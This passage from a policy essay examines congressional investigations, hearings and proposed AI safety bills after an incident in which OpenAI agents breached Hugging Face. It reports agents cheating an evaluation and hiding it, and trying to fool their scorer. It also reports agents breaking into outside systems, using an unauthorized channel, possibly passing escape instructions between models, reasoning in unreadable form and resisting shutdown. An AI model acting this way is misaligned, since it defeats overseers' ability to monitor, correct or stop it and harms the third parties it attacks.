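The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but the Supreme Court upheld Congress's power to conduct them in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927). The case arose from a Senate inquiry into how Harry Daugherty had managed the Justice Department as attorney general. The Senate twice summoned his brother Mally, who ran a bank in Ohio, and ordered his arrest when he did not appear. The Court held that Congress may compel people to supply information because legislators cannot write sensible laws without it and many people will not volunteer it.

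That reasoning ties the power to lawmaking. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), a labor organizer had told the House Un-American Activities Committee about himself but refused to name people he believed had left the Communist Party. The Court threw out his conviction because the committee had not made clear how its questions bore on its subject, and it said Congress may not "expose for the sake of exposure". In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), about House subpoenas for Donald Trump's financial records, the Court repeated that Congress may not use a subpoena to enforce the law. It also set a stricter test for subpoenas seeking a president's papers, under which courts must ask, among other things, whether Congress could get the information elsewhere and whether the subpoena is broader than necessary.

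An inquiry into the Hugging Face breach would easily pass these tests because several bills on AI agents are pending, but an inquiry meant to prove OpenAI guilty of a crime would be less likely to pass.

Lying to a committee or defying a valid subpoena is a crime. Steve Bannon served four months in prison in 2024 for defying a subpoena. Individuals can refuse to incriminate themselves, but companies cannot, and must hand over subpoenaed records. Most inquiries start with a letter that nobody is obliged to answer, so they never reach the subpoena stage.

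### Hawley's letter to OpenAI

Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the first report of Josh Hawley's investigation, quotes him calling OpenAI "reckless" for not doing more once its researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. In a letter of 9 September, Hawley asked Sam Altman 16 questions and gave him until 1 October to reply.

According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), Hawley wanted a timestamped timeline, the identity of every model involved and an explanation of why the tests continued after earlier signs of trouble. He asked about a second wave of attacks, aimed at OpenAI's internal systems. He also requested source code, logs, internal communications and the agreements governing the outside investigators' work.

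Some of the requested information would fill important gaps. METR and Redwood Research did not review how OpenAI had investigated the breach. Hawley also complained that the two groups could not query the unreleased model involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. The request for source code is harder to defend, because source code is a company's most valuable secret and a Senate office is not an obviously safe place to keep it.

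It is unclear what Hawley received. News coverage of his hearing, held the day before the deadline, mentions no answers. OpenAI publicly responded to his letter by saying it had already investigated and published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*.

House Democrats had already asked OpenAI whether one model had left instructions to help the next escape its constraints (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). They also wanted internal logs of the incident, but OpenAI provided only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). A follow-up letter from Rep. Casar's office objects that the company's response pointed to a conference presentation, a blog post and the METR and Redwood findings, all of them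 public. Mother Jones expected Hawley to do no better and called his probe a "mild concession" to growing opposition to the AI industry.

A company takes a bigger risk by ignoring a state attorney general than by ignoring a senator, because attorneys general can sue under existing laws. On 1 October California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Iowa's Brenna Bird, a Republican, is leading attorneys general from 15 states, including Texas and Utah, in seeking information about the same breach.

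### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley's Senate subcommittee on disaster management held a hearing called "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". He invited Altman, who declined. OpenAI told Roll Call that the invitation had arrived the previous Friday, and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but there is no public record of private meetings, and the company had sent a signatory to the White House the day before.

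The five witnesses, all from outside the AI companies, testified under oath. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), METR's president, Chris Painter, told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, and that some had spent days hiding how they cheated on it. He called the Hugging Face attack "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious goal. In its August assessment, METR had identified that goal as fooling the system that scored the agents' work.

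Marius Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior. He recommended requiring independent evaluators inside the companies while they develop models and use them internally. He also wanted developers to preserve a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, in a form people can read. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how far off systems were from communicating in ways humans could not interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn replied. He explained that researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before and that he knew of no reliable solution.

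Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, a firm that protects industrial equipment from hackers, described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker toward the network that runs the utility's equipment and tried thousands of password combinations. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette asked Congress for better sharing of threat information and a clearer federal contact for utilities under attack, neither of which would regulate AI companies.

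The other two witnesses were Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Paul Ohm, a law professor. Kokotajlo warned of companies putting AI systems in charge of building their successors. Ohm thought the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices already offered one way to hold developers accountable. He called for strict liability in cases where AI agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

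Hawley used the hearing to promote his liability bill and rejected the plan AI executives were proposing. "No to the antitrust exemption," he said, according to MeriTalk. "No to them writing the regulations." He did not know whether AI threatened humanity, but thought that companies that warn of such a threat should not escape responsibility for the damage they do.

Most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were more worried about China. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa wanted stronger safeguards but no pause, because China would not pause either. Ashley Moody of Florida was closer to Hawley and asked about fraud, harm to children and incident-reporting laws. Gallego doubted the premise behind Scott's and Ernst's concerns, and asked why a government that restricts the internet so tightly would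 let rogue agents loose in its own economy.

The hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the liability bill the next day, but Congress had passed no AI safety law by early December.

### The free-market case for hearings

Hearings avoid several of the problems that free-market writers see in rules. A committee questions the company that had the accident and leaves its smaller competitors alone, so new companies don't need a compliance department to enter the market. Testimony also cannot lock in a technical standard. If existing law already deals with the problem, Congress doesn't have to pass a new one.

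Hearings can also help markets and courts work. They can give customers and insurers facts that only the developers have, and give juries a record of what the industry was warned about.

Libertarians have another reason to value Congress's investigative power because Congress can use it on the government. The Commerce Department shut off Fable 5 in June without publishing its criteria, and a committee could demand them. When Trump and JD Vance pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, John Curtis, a Utah Republican, asked, "Who in our government weighed in? What did they tell the board?" *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists his questions among dozens of statements about inquiries that lawmakers want or plan.

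### Jawboning, theater and rules to come

Jawboning is government pressure on a private company without a legal order. The Supreme Court limited it in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting, Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties to the NRA. According to the NRA, she also privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices held unanimously that, if this was true, she had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize and persuade, but they may not threaten punishment to suppress speech through a third party.

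Vullo regulated the companies she was pressing, which made her threat credible. A legislator usually has less power to punish. In 2023 a federal appeals court found that Senator Elizabeth Warren had not coerced Amazon when she criticized it in a letter for promoting a book about Covid-19, partly because one senator could not penalize the company on her own. A committee chairman who can issue subpoenas and advance a bill comes closer to coercion.

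The ruling also protects speech rather than business decisions in general. Hawley's questions about a hacking incident have little to do with speech, but his 2025 chatbot investigation did involve it, because it concerned what chatbots say to children. *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from Sen. Hawley's office, reproduces a letter telling a company that its products were responsible for grave harm. If a senator privately told OpenAI to delay a model or expect trouble, the company might have no First Amendment claim. A free-market reader should therefore want the pressure to happen in public, where others can at least see it.

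A good deal of evidence supports the complaint that hearings are political theater. In January 2024 Hawley got Mark Zuckerberg to stand up at a Senate hearing and apologize to the parents of children harmed online. The main bill on children's safety passed the Senate that summer and died in the House. Lau and colleagues report that Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, greeted this November's election results by joking about planting "new forests" to print all the subpoenas. He was replying to someone who had suggested televised trials of technology executives.

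Some conservatives also fear that hearings lead to new rules. The September hearing gives them some evidence. The chairman was sponsoring a bill, no witness came from an AI company or a free-market institute, and Hobbhahn recommended a requirement that would create demand for the kind of work his organization does. Cato or R Street could have supplied a witness to argue the other side. But this fear cannot be an objection to hearings themselves, because under *McGrain* Congress can investigate only as an aid to making laws, so conservatives who want better or fewer laws have to win the argument at hearings.

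### What the inquiries have produced

The response to Congress's requests in 2026 seems to have depended on what the requesters could do next.

| Request | Power behind it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| House Democrats' questions to OpenAI, August | None, since the minority controls no committee | Partial reply, a week late |
| Hawley's letter to OpenAI, 9 September | Subcommittee chairman, no subpoena | No reply reported |
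| Hawley's invitation to Altman, 25 September | Subcommittee chairman, no subpoena | Declined |
| House chairmen's letter to Huang, 12 November | Explicit threat of a subpoena | 12-hour interview on 1 December |

The letter to Huang came from three Republican committee chairmen investigating how restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. They gave him a day to confirm in writing "or a subpoena will be issued", according to The Vanguard USA's *House Chairs Set Nov. 13 Deadline for Huang, Nvidia Counsel* (2026). His case is not fully comparable to Altman's, because Huang was already at the center of a scandal and had more reason to cooperate.

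The Nvidia interviews brought out new facts. Huang acknowledged that he had at times left his phones and computers with a businesswoman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, according to AP's *Jensen Huang testifies publicly as the scrutiny of Nvidia deepens*. He said he did not believe she was a spy and had no reason to think anything was taken. The next day Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, contradicted parts of Huang's account, lawmakers told reporters. Teter said the woman had asked Huang for a job handling government relations in China, which Huang had not mentioned, according to WKNO's *WATCH LIVE* (2026). Private interviews let committee staff compare two transcripts, which is not possible for a senator with a few minutes of televised questions.

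By contrast, the September hearing produced little new information about OpenAI. Painter's main figures had been public since August, and nobody there could explain why the company had let the tests continue.

Evidence that hearings change what companies do is suggestive at best. Before Huang testified, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were, but it was also facing new export bills and had lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of his resignation. In September 2025, on the day parents testified to Hawley's subcommittee about chatbots and suicide, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages. Adam Raine's parents had sued the company three weeks earlier, so the hearing may have affected only the timing.

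### Democratic committees and the select committee proposal

Trump cannot veto a hearing, so Democrats will be able to summon any AI executive once the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. House Democrats wanted the chief executives to testify under oath in August, but as the minority they needed Speaker Mike Johnson's cooperation. Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and a Democrat will decide whether to pursue the questions he put to OpenAI.

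Many of the promises Hendrix and Jackson collected in late November concern Nvidia and the administration's role in its affairs. Others concern surveillance contractors and Google's plan to cut off its search engine for schools that disable AI for students. Outside groups and some Democrats also want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents, the subject closest to the Hugging Face breach.

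Subpoenas could be hard to enforce. Congress refers criminal contempt to the Justice Department, which answers to Trump, so a company on good terms with the White House might risk defying a subpoena in the hope that prosecutors would not act. The Senate can also ask a federal court to enforce its subpoenas against private parties, but litigation takes time. A request for the White House's messages to Nvidia's directors would probably face the stricter *Mazars* test.

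Democrats have not decided who should investigate. John Hickenlooper wants a select committee, a panel that Congress creates for a single subject, to combine the Senate's work on AI. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland backed a joint committee of both chambers. Ron Wyden of Oregon, the incoming Finance chairman, wanted to see the details first, according to WFTV. Ted Cruz said taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense".

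Cruz chairs one of those committees, but his objection still has merit. AI raises different problems in medicine, banking and defense, and the committees that know those industries can better judge whether existing law covers them. A panel that deals only with AI also has a reason to keep finding AI problems. But a single expert staff could learn to read incident logs, and an executive could answer one set of questions instead of six.

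Some incoming Democratic chairmen were privately making Cruz's argument to protect their own jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had declined in October to rule out a select panel in the House. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats reelected as their leader over Van Hollen on 1 December, had not said where he stood.

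## Safety standards, testing and audits

A congressional committee can ask OpenAI why its agents broke into Hugging Face, but it cannot make the company test its next model. To get models tested, the government needs either the companies' cooperation or a statute, and Republicans have proposed versions of both. Donald Trump's June 2026 executive order invites developers to submit their models for testing. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to publish what they know, and the larger ones to pay outsiders to check it. A bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar developers from releasing a model until they had given the Energy Department everything it requested.

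### Disclosure and permission

A disclosure rule requires a company to tell the public or an agency certain facts about a model, but lets the company release it when it chooses, even if the agency does nothing. A permission rule makes the company wait for an official's approval, so an agency can keep the model off the market by doing nothing. Free-market writers care so much about what happens when an agency doesn't act because people seldom blame officials for delaying a good product.

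In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Milton Friedman distinguished three kinds of occupational regulation. Registration puts people on an official list, and the government cannot refuse anyone willing to sign. Certification lets the government vouch for some practitioners without stopping others from working. Licensing forbids anyone to work without approval. Friedman thought registration was the easiest to justify and licensing the hardest, because members of an occupation usually end up controlling the board that licenses them. But he acknowledged one respectable argument for licensing, which is that an incompetent doctor might start an epidemic and infect people who never chose him. That argument would largely apply to an AI model that helped someone make a pathogen.

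Disclosure rules are also easier for officials to enforce than a requirement for government approval, because an agency has to check only whether a company has published a report and whether the report is true. To approve a model, the agency would have to know whether it is safe, and nobody yet has a reliable test for that. Adam Thierer is open to federal transparency requirements, and Kevin Frazier thinks California's disclosure law helps customers compare companies. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, proposed making AI companies publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who reveal problems. He withdrew the proposal earlier this year and plans to bring it back.

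Some libertarians object even to disclosure rules, because they consider a duty to publish compelled speech. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content. A legal duty to keep published promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development, which no law could force it to keep. If breaking the pledge had carried a fine, the company's lawyers might have advised against making it.

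A bigger weakness of disclosure is that the people most at risk may be unable to use the information. A buyer who reads that a model is erratic can choose another, and an insurer can raise the premium. But a hospital whose network is under attack from someone else's AI agent gains little from having read the developer's report, except perhaps evidence for a lawsuit. Disclosure therefore helps least with harm to bystanders, the kind of harm Friedman thought could justify intervention.

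### Voluntary testing

The main federal body for testing AI models is CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. It cannot compel companies to cooperate, so it tests their models under voluntary agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day.

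Trump's executive order of 2 June created another voluntary channel and put different officials in charge. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, calls the order a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump was going to sign on 21 May. He rejected that draft hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. But *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the two versions as nearly identical.

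The order, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which AI systems count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of how well a model can hack. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order gives NIST only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI.

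The order meets two of the conditions that Friedman and Hayek set. Hacking harms people who never dealt with the developer, and the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that no company does. The burden on developers also seems mild, since they lose a month at most. BGR expects some people to object to the 30 days but considers the voluntary framework a workable start. The order's tests don't cover biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control.

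Hayek wanted government to act by rules fixed and announced in advance, so that people can plan around them. A classified threshold does not allow that. It is also weak on equal application, because two companies with similar models cannot tell whether the NSA is treating them alike.

It is also unclear how safe a company would be in refusing to give the NSA its 30 days. Section 3(c) of the order states that the section does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. But that limit applies only to that section, and ten days later the Commerce Department used its export powers against Fable 5. Developers deciding whether to refuse are presumably aware of this.

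### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in early June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity, research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Parts of it would have written existing federal programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

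On 23 July the two sponsors introduced the frontier part as a separate 74-page bill. Republicans Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin and Democrats Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, who had all backed the draft, joined them.

Dean Ball and Gillian Hadfield both wanted a central role for CAISI, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does not mention it. The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint, to write the rules, license assessors and review incident reports. Its only funding for this work is a fee on large developers, which would cover only the cost of keeping a register of them. The under secretary might borrow CAISI's staff, but the bill would not add more.

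The bill sorts developers by size, and those in each tier must also do everything required of the tier below.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Public report at release; confidential report of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Published safety plan, yearly audit, registration, regular summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
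| Very large | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organization, with a report at least every six months |

### A developer just above the threshold

A training run of 10^26 operations is expensive but no longer only for giants. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes about 70 million chip-hours, which at $2 an hour costs about $140 million. Suppose a company has spent $400 million on AI over three years, earned $30 million in revenue and is now training a model slightly above the threshold. The bill would require the following of it:

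1. The company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run. It does not have to register or tell anyone.
2. If someone steals the model's weights, or the company loses control of the model, it must report this to the under secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it. The same deadline applies if the model deceives the company to get around its controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless the company was running a test designed to provoke that behavior. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell the police or another law enforcement agency.
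3. By the day of release, the company must publish a report on the model. It has to give a way to contact the company, the model's languages and intended uses, and any restrictions on it. It must also include the results of any assessment of catastrophic risk that the company made under its safety plan. A company this small needs no safety plan, so on a literal reading that part of the report could be empty.
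4. The company may black out trade secrets and security details. It must explain what kind of material it removed and send the under secretary the full version.
5. It then releases the model without waiting for an answer. A significant change, such as publishing the weights, requires a new report.
6. If it breaks these rules, the US attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports can sue too. An honest and reasonable misstatement in a release report is not a violation.
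7. If the company grows past both the revenue and the spending limits for a large developer, it has 90 days to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor and register. If the law is new, it has until the law's first anniversary.

For this company, the FRONTIER Act requires almost nothing but disclosure. The bill requires a large developer to register before it may develop or operate a frontier model, but this is registration in Friedman's sense. The company lists its owners, addresses and contacts and pays the fee, and the under secretary cannot refuse to register it.

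The penalties are harder on small companies, however. A report one month late could cost this company $30 million, three years of its revenue. The same fine for a full year would cost OpenAI $365 million, less than 1 percent of its reported annualized revenue in August. A court could impose less, but a small company cannot count on that.

The size limits also have a gap, because a developer must exceed both the revenue and the spending figure to move up a tier. A laboratory that spent billions on research and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised about $3 billion before it had a product. Such a company would have to report incidents, but it would not have to publish a plan, have an auditor or, as long as it did not release its models, issue release reports. This exemption is strange, because the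 Hugging Face breach began with models that OpenAI had not released.

The bill is also unclear about start-ups that adapt another company's model. It counts the computing used in the original training and in any training a developer adds later. A small firm that retrained a larger company's open-weight model might qualify as a frontier developer without paying for a large training run.

### What auditors and assessors would do

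A large developer's auditor would check whether the company follows its own safety plan. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Assessors of very large developers would have the harder task of judging whether the plan and its execution are good enough.

Under the bill, precautions are good enough if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is close to Friedman's balancing of gains against costs, and a free-market reader can hardly object to it in principle. But nobody can measure the probabilities. Before licensing an assessor, the under secretary would have to find that every element of its methods is adequate to ensure that result, so officials would still face Hayek's knowledge problem when judging assessors.

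Friedman's warning about licensing applies here to the assessors rather than the AI companies, since a licensed profession has an interest in keeping newcomers out. The bill partly guards against this by requiring assessors to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the industry, which would also partly answer Sacks's complaint about METR's ties to Anthropic. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report would also have to cover barriers to entry.

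Assessors would have an incentive to demand too much caution, because they could lose their license for approving a company whose precautions proved inadequate but would lose at most a client by being too strict. They would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Conservatives who prefer courts to regulators have good reason to dislike this immunity, because it removes the ordinary penalty for careless work. But without the immunity, few organizations would risk their existence by vouching for a frontier model.

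An assessor would recommend corrections but could not stop a release. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about them, and a week later the assessor would give an opinion on whether that was enough. The bill fines companies that miss these deadlines or withhold access. It sets no fine for rejecting the advice, although the under secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could issue an emergency order.

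The bill partly addresses the concern that there will be too few assessors. The duty to hire one begins a year after the under secretary first licenses an organization with room for a client, so no company could break the law merely because no assessor existed. But a single assessor with room for one client would start that one-year period for every company in the tier.

### Conservative objections and the sponsors' answers

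Franklin disputed the claim that the bill would crush small companies. He said it covers a handful of companies, "not the startups and innovators driving America's AI ecosystem", because of its research and development spending thresholds (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026). He is right about audits and safety plans, but not quite right about release and incident reports, which the bill requires regardless of spending.

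Thierer's worry about a false baseline of safety applies less to a law that lets each company write its own plan. But the under secretary would still set minimum requirements for those plans within 180 days and review them every year, and a company could treat these minimums as its target.

Some conservatives fear that the law would expand. The under secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but never lower them, so officials could not extend the law to smaller companies without going back to Congress. This protects newcomers, but more dangers would fall outside the law over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. The executive order avoids that problem by testing what a model can do, but its threshold is secret. The FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, which would have bothered Friedman.

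The bill's definition of catastrophic risk fits Friedman's concern for third parties fairly well. It covers only dangers involving death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as damage. But a company like OpenAI could pay $1 billion, so a strict follower of Friedman might leave an accident of that size to the courts and set the figure much higher for the richest companies.

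Houchin defended the bill by citing the breach that OpenAI had admitted two days before the bill was introduced. "This is exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors," she said. The bill would have changed little about that admission, which OpenAI made a day after tracing the intrusion to its agents, well within the 72 hours the bill allows. A report in late May, when a team at OpenAI noticed agents using an unauthorized channel, would have been much more useful. But it is doubtful that the bill would have required one, because it makes loss of control reportable without defining it.

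Not every leading company seems to want the bill. Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft of its own, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That draft would have evaluators register with the Commerce Department, whereas the FRONTIER Act requires a license, and would have a judge decide whether to halt a model. Friedman would have preferred both features. Charlie Bullock, co-author of *Radical Optionality*, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The company's version is the less bureaucratic of the two, though anyone who suspects regulatory capture can reasonably ask why a company is writing the law that would govern it.

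### The Energy Department testing bill

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Its threshold is also 10^26 operations, but it has no tiers, so the company in the example would have the same duties as OpenAI. Every developer above the threshold would have to join a testing program at the Energy Department, whose national laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons. Government staff would test the models, sometimes in classified settings, and attack them as a hostile user would. Developers would have to give the department whatever it needed for the tests, which could include their code, training data and model weights.

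The bill bans release by a developer that refuses to take part in testing or fails to supply what the department has asked for, and the fine is at least $1 million a day. A company that cooperated fully could legally release a model that had failed every test. But the department would decide what it needed to see, and a company could not sell its product while it was still collecting documents. An official who wanted to stop a release could keep asking questions, so the bill is closer to a requirement to get permission than its wording suggests.

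The program would also have to give Congress options for permanent oversight, including possible nationalization, which explains much of *Reason*'s alarm.

This design has a better case than the others on government knowledge, because only people with access to secrets can judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear device would work, and many of those people work for the Energy Department. Its case on third-party harm is mixed. The incidents the program would study include loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure, but also serious erosion of economic competition and labor markets. Someone who loses a job to a cheaper method has been harmed by competition, and Friedman would not have called that a neighborhood effect.

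Hawley's bill does worst on equal application and cost. A minimum fine of $1 million a day would matter little to the leading companies but would bankrupt a small one within weeks. Storing the weights of several frontier models at one department would also give foreign spies an obvious target. Hawley argues that such drawbacks are worth accepting because national security, civil liberties and workers' protections should not come second to AI. His bill has one advantage over the FRONTIER Act for anyone worried about permanent bureaucracies, since its program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

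### The Senate talks

John Thune wanted a milder law. He told reporters on 14 September that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me" (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026, *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). His plan with Amy Klobuchar is a disclosure measure that relies on testing and reporting.

A Senate draft that Reuters described at the same time went further, creating a duty of care for AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care resembles the negligence standard that courts already apply, so conservatives who trust tort law could probably accept it. A power to block models is a permission rule, at least for the models an agency considers unsafe.

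A deal looked close for about a week. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. On 15 September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But Trump opposed regulation, and Congress left to campaign. On 4 December, AP reported that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

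### Where the bills stand

The executive order is the only one of these designs in force. Trump or his successor can change or withdraw it at any time.

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Like the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, it will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

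Trahan has begun rewriting her bill for the new majority and may go ahead without Obernolte. She released an outline on 19 November, but the full text was still unpublished ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The revision would expand incident reporting and leave stricter state laws in place. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for companies whose AI largely builds its own successors (recursive self-improvement), according to Lau and colleagues.

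Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who may chair the Senate Intelligence Committee, would have NIST lead a process to test and verify models, according to Crowell & Moring. That could give CAISI the role it lacks in the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress".

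Trahan's revision would still need Republican votes to override a veto. Republicans who ignored the July bill may end up negotiating over a stricter one, and they would most likely start from Obernolte's original text.

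## Emergency shutdown powers

Testers and auditors try to find a dangerous model before it does harm. If they miss one, someone must be able to shut it down after customers have started using it. A law could require the developer to be able to switch its system off, an engineering duty like fitting an emergency stop to a factory machine. It could also let an official order the developer to use the switch, which raises a question about state power.

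American law has no general rule of either kind. Companies are not required to keep a way to intervene in their models, according to a BBC report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office reprinted as *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC that the industry has a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

Companies can already shut off most frontier models, because the leading ones run their best models on computers they own or rent and can cut off access much as any website can. Anthropic did this to two models at short notice in June. OpenAI's difficulty in July was detecting the problem, since its agents had been entering Hugging Face's systems for about eight days before its monitoring raised an alarm. A shutdown switch matters more for agents that work deep inside customers' systems, where stopping them could leave a task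 half done. The switch could also fail when needed. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that some tests have found models resisting shutdown.

### Kennedy's emergency button

As Senator John Kennedy described it, his AI Emergency Button Act would only require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to have a shutdown switch, and the company would decide when to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that he was worried about AI that improves itself until people can no longer control it.

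On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to approve the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a libertarian-leaning Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. Touchberry (2026), in *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*, called the episode Congress's latest failed attempt to advance AI legislation.

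Much of the conservative press took Paul's side. Bolt (2026), in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill*, said Paul was right. RedState's *Senate Bill to Stop an AI 'Terminator' Throttled* (2026) quoted Kennedy's claim that the bill "doesn't put government in charge in any way" and replied that it still sounded like Washington telling a company how to make its products.

The reply is accurate, but Friedrich Hayek accepted rules of that kind when he allowed governments to require precautions with poisons. Paul's complaint about procedure seems stronger. He said it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor, and Kennedy himself called the bill imperfect, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*. The worry about prescription software is easier to address, since Congress could limit the duty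 to models above a certain size.

Kennedy's approach has a different weakness. The company could choose not to use the switch. A company that would lose a great deal of revenue by stopping, and could never pay for a catastrophe in full, has too little reason to use it early. Kennedy would presumably answer that a company with a working switch at least has a choice. He told Fox News Digital that his caucus had no appetite for doing anything. John Thune, the majority leader, saw no urgency either. He offered an updated version of a bill that the Commerce Committee approved in 2024, and blamed Democrats for holding it up.

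### The AI Kill Switch Act

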